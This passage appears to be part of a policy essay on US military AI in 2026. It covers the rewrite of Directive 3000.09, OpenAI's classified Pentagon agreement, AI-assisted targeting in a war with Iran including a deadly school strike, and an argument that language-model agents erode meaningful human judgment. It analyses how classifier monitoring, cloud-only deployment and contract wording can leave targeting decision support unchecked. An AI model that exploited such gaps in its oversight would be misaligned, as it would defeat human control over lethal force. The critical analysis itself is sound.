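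Alpha-1, the directorate's "AI scaffolding" project, might have helped with testing, since the label suggests shared tools for building and running models. In March 2024, weeks after Larson left, the directorate had a division for AI scaffolding and integration led by Xavier Lugo, a Navy captain who spoke at CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Under Directive 3000.09, the CDAO must help develop common tools for testing AI in weapons, but it is unclear whether Alpha-1 supplied any.

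### Two recorded talks and the lessons of Ukraine

Larson may have said more in two longer conversations, a talk at The AI Conference in 2023 and a podcast recorded at Anduril in April 2024, but neither has a known transcript. The podcast's page, Second Front's *Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), describes him as discussing "strategic shifts necessitated by recent global events". The longer show notes, All Quiet on the Second Front's *Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), also mention adapting defence policy to keep pace with technology.

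These are the publisher's descriptions, not quotations. They do not specify a war, lesson or rule, or mention human oversight, so there is no lesson of Larson's to compare with the evidence from Ukraine. Anduril would have had a commercial interest in looser rules on autonomous weapons, but the notes do not show that Larson argued for them.

Others did draw lessons from Ukraine at the time. Karlin called the war an "extraordinary laboratory" and said it was probably the main case study for military AI. At the CSIS event in January 2024, Horowitz pointed to the contest between Russian and Ukrainian jamming. His host, Gregory Allen, said that a remotely piloted craft with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous. Horowitz agreed, and also said the war showed the value of cheap weapons in large numbers. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which he was helping to shape, aimed to field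 several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

Jamming is a strong argument for autonomy in the last stretch of flight. If an operator picks out a tank and the link then drops, onboard guidance can finish the attack on that tank. Such a drone is only semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no senior review. Letting the drone choose the tank is a further step, which jamming alone does not justify. A military might still want to take that step, for example if jamming covers the whole area and no operator can see what is there.

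Jamming also removes a safeguard, because the operator can no longer call the drone off. All human judgment then has to come before launch, and the limits on time and area matter much more. Under the directive, a drone that cannot stay within those limits and cannot reach its operator has to break off the attack.

None of this is evidence about accuracy. Karlin and Horowitz, both officials who wanted the Pentagon to adopt more AI, gave no figures for how often AI-guided weapons in Ukraine hit the right target. The best indication so far is Manson's report that Maven's detection fell sharply in the Ukrainian snow. Analysts could catch some of those mistakes, but nobody could have caught them on a drone cut off by jamming.

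### The order to rewrite the directive, 2026

The 2023 directive was still in force in May 2025, more than a year after Larson left the Pentagon. Pressure to field AI faster grew after that. In January 2026 the Department of War issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

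On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", for rigorous testing, and for AI that respects the chain of command. It does not mention the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

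Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week later that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Such a law would be harder to undo than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions needed only an update, but that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

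No revised directive has come to light since the September deadline, so the version of January 2023 is the latest one known.

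## OpenAI's military work and its limits, 2025–2026

On 26 February 2026 Larson gave a keynote on AI infrastructure to government contractors. The next day OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work, and the day after that the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Larson spoke about government in general, and GovCon Wire's report of the speech does not mention targeting or weapons.

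Larson said public servants often expect commercial AI to be as capable, safe and trustworthy in government work as it is elsewhere. "You can't just slap these into sensitive public sector domains," he said. In his view, the agencies that use AI best spend a large part of their budgets on trust and safety. He said that nobody can solve reliability problems "in the abstract", and that agencies need "meaningful feedback loops" to the teams building the models.

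That is sensible advice for office software, where a user can report a bad summary and the lab can fix the cause. Targeting errors are much harder to learn from, because the evidence is usually secret and people may already be dead. Larson did not say how his point would apply to targeting.

He also said that the gap between what AI can do and how people use it was growing. Many officials still asked him about drafting emails and summarising reports, which ChatGPT could already do in 2022. He blamed a lack of computing power and a purchasing system that he dated to before the Second World War. In 2023, as an official, he had called the benefits of generative AI "unrealized and unproved". By 2026 he attributed much of the problem to the customer. The models had improved enormously in between, so his principles may not have changed, but he was now also selling the models. More computing power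 and closer work with laboratories would both bring OpenAI business.

When Larson joined Arkenstone's board in July, he said too many companies "underestimate what it takes to become a trusted government supplier", ExecutiveBiz reported. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Larson said it would make unclassified work more efficient (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Much of that work is routine paperwork. In February he had told contractors that this kind of work did not amount to a real mission capability.

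No statement by Larson about the classified agreement has come to light. Its terms, and the arguments for them below, are OpenAI's.

### The February agreement

Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon had already asked to use the chatbot for "all lawful uses" in unclassified work, which would stop OpenAI from adding its own restrictions. The company spent months considering whether its employees would accept this.

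For classified work, OpenAI announced three limits in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

- no mass domestic surveillance;
- no directing of autonomous weapon systems;
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring.

OpenAI relies partly on engineering to enforce its limits on military use. Its models run only on remote cloud servers, not on "edge" devices, which can include drones and aircraft. OpenAI also runs its own "safety stack", which includes programs called classifiers that can flag forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to help the government and monitor the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026).

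On 2 March OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance and said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service without a new agreement. Read literally, this assurance also covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run part of Maven. It does not cover combat commands such as US Central Command, which uses the Maven Smart System to choose targets.

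### What the weapons clause leaves open

OpenAI publicly states its limit on autonomous weapons without exceptions, but the contract language it published is narrower. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The ban on using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That condition matters because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but has no general rule that a person must control each strike. If "human control" means approving each strike, the clause would forbid very little, because department policy seldom requires such approval, with nuclear weapons the clear exception. If the phrase means whatever the directive requires, the clause forbids only what the directive already forbids. Either way, the published wording adds little to existing policy on autonomous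 weapons.

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule keeps its models from powering fully autonomous weapons, because that would require edge deployment. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its link, but less so for one with a good connection, which could in principle take instructions from a distant server. OpenAI's classifiers and staff would then have to catch the forbidden use.

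None of this does much to limit decision support. A model could read intelligence reports overnight, rank 200 buildings as possible targets and draft a reason for striking each, and an officer could approve 50 of them in the morning. The model would not have independently directed a weapon. The clause also bars it from taking over high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but the officer would have given that approval. The clause requires rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09 only for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which excludes a ranking tool that is separate from any weapon. OpenAI's safeguards might still block such a request, but the published terms do not require them to.

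### The critics and the Anthropic dispute

The Intercept (2026) objected that the public cannot check OpenAI's assurances. Altman had written that the Pentagon agreed with the company's principles and "reflects them in law and policy", but the article told readers not to expect proof.

OpenAI replies that its cloud setup lets it independently verify that nobody crosses the limits, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that OpenAI would not know about a breach, but outsiders still have to trust a company that would lose a major customer by reporting one.

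Altman also told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Staff might approve of one military operation and oppose another, he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." His statement is compatible with the agreement if OpenAI restricts types of use and leaves individual operations to the government. But it also means the company would not object to a lawful strike just because it thought the strike was reckless.

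Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Talks collapsed in February. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued in March, and in late August a judge ruled that the label was unlawful, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. OpenAI had told the government that it opposed the label.

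When asked why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and not Anthropic's, Altman said Anthropic appeared to want specific bans in the contract, whereas OpenAI was comfortable with "citing applicable laws" (Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*). This matters because, unlike a specific ban, one that depends on policy may not survive a change in that policy.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

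The war on Iran that began on 28 February was a large test of the kind of decision support the agreement does not rule out, though it involved another company's model. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons to attack them. The system included Anthropic's Claude. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Hours earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

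Accounts of what Claude did vary in detail. Air Force Times says Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, and that the software generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

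O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the total number of targets struck rose from 1,000 on the opening day to 13,000 within a month, or roughly 400 a day after the opening day. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, in which case the 1,000 figure overstates how quickly the system can find new ones.

The strikes also did not win the war. By late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. A targeting system can work well in a war with a bad strategy, so the stalemate is not evidence that it selected the wrong targets.

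The strike on a primary school in Minab is much more direct evidence of a targeting failure. On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). The evidence suggests that the military relied on old intelligence. It believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* story, reported that an analyst had noticed changes there years before, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share the information. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that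 the military then delayed its review to investigate further because the failures went back years.

Who or what put the school on the target list remains disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported early on that its sources blamed people. In September a Bloomberg investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased review, listed overreliance on AI, outdated satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. Erfan (2026) summarised the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline much stronger than those findings. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

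These accounts can all be broadly right. If people left an old record in a database, software could have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer could have approved that recommendation without seeing anything wrong. Blaming only the human or only the AI would then leave out how the error passed from one to the other.

The final decision is also less clear than officials' general assurances suggest. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made it, but this was an informed guess from outside the chain of command. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. No public account shows who approved the strike, what evidence that person saw or how long the check took.

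The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). No release is known since. Meanwhile, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. That could help, since software can compare thousands of old target records with recent images and flag the ones that no longer match. But it would be a poor fix if officers skipped their own check whenever the software flagged nothing.

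### Davidovic's argument about language-model agents

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that agents built on language models move interpretation and initiative away from people, even when a person approves the strike. An agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, choosing what to look up and which tools to use.

An agent's conclusions are harder to check than those of Maven's first detectors, which helps explain the worry. A detector drew a box around a truck, and the analyst could look at the same video and disagree. An agent might pick six of 300 reports, conclude from them that a building is a command post, and recommend striking it that night. The officer sees a clear paragraph and a button to approve the strike. To disagree, he would need to know about the other 294 reports, or to have wondered about the building before the agent raised it. He still makes the final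 decision, but he bases it mostly on the software's selection and analysis.

Automation bias makes this worse, but even a careful and sceptical officer can only judge the options and evidence in front of him.

The best reply is that commanders have always relied on others to filter information. A general who approves a strike has not read every intercepted message, and his staff decide what he sees, but we usually still think he exercised judgment. An agent could improve this process by linking each claim to its source and searching for evidence against its own recommendation. At Minab, analysts and databases failed to get a crucial note to the people who needed it. An agent with access to both systems might have found it.

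I think this reply shows that delegation alone is not the problem, but it is less convincing at scale. A commander can question a staff officer, and another analyst may read the same reports differently. If one model prepares every recommendation, the same blind spot can affect thousands of them. Links to sources help only if someone has time to open them. A useful test would be to plant bad recommendations in exercises and count how many the officers catch. I know of no published test of this kind for the Maven Smart System.

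### OpenAI's principles and Pentagon policy to December 2026

Sasha Baker, Larson's colleague at OpenAI, endorsed "appropriate human judgment" in April and emphasized training a generation of analysts and service members to keep applying it, according to Nextgov. She said AI's effects could range from changes in paperwork to "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle", and added that no language model was foolproof. Baker knows the Pentagon's standard well, since in September 2023 she was acting under secretary of defense for policy, whose office takes part in senior reviews of autonomous weapons. Her remarks are not evidence of Larson's view.

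OpenAI went further on 8 July, when it published national security principles accepting much of the problem Davidovic describes. It says human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess it. The company promises to consider whether a system allows real judgment, not only whether a person is nominally in the loop.

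The same principles do not rule out targeting, but they subject it to "heightened scrutiny". They require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but not "a human decision on every discrete system action". This is very close to Directive 3000.09 and looser than February's flat limit on directing autonomous weapons. A weapon that chose its own targets within properly authorised bounds could satisfy the July text.

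OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the February restrictions as consistent with the new principles, which also cover its existing Pentagon work. The two are compatible if the contract is stricter than the general policy, but a future contract could then drop the current one's flat ban without breaking the principles. The principles set no error rate or minimum review time for targeting tools. OpenAI plans to share precedents from individual cases within the company, subject to legal and security rules.

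The company also says that elected institutions, not OpenAI, should oversee the government, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. In August it offered oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and said it would pilot tools for examining the inputs and outputs behind AI-assisted decisions (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). This partly answers The Intercept's objection, since authorised reviewers could get evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's word, though the public still could not see it. In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as a national security adviser.

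The Pentagon has meanwhile pushed for wider use of AI. Hegseth had told everyone to use it daily, and by the end of August GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about three million.

The overdue update of Directive 3000.09 would test the limits in OpenAI's contract. The company says the agreement refers to weapons policy as it stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published clause gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in the sentence about testing, but the sentence on autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Other parts of the contract may settle which policy applies, but on the published wording alone, the department could argue that its newest policy decides when a human must be in control.
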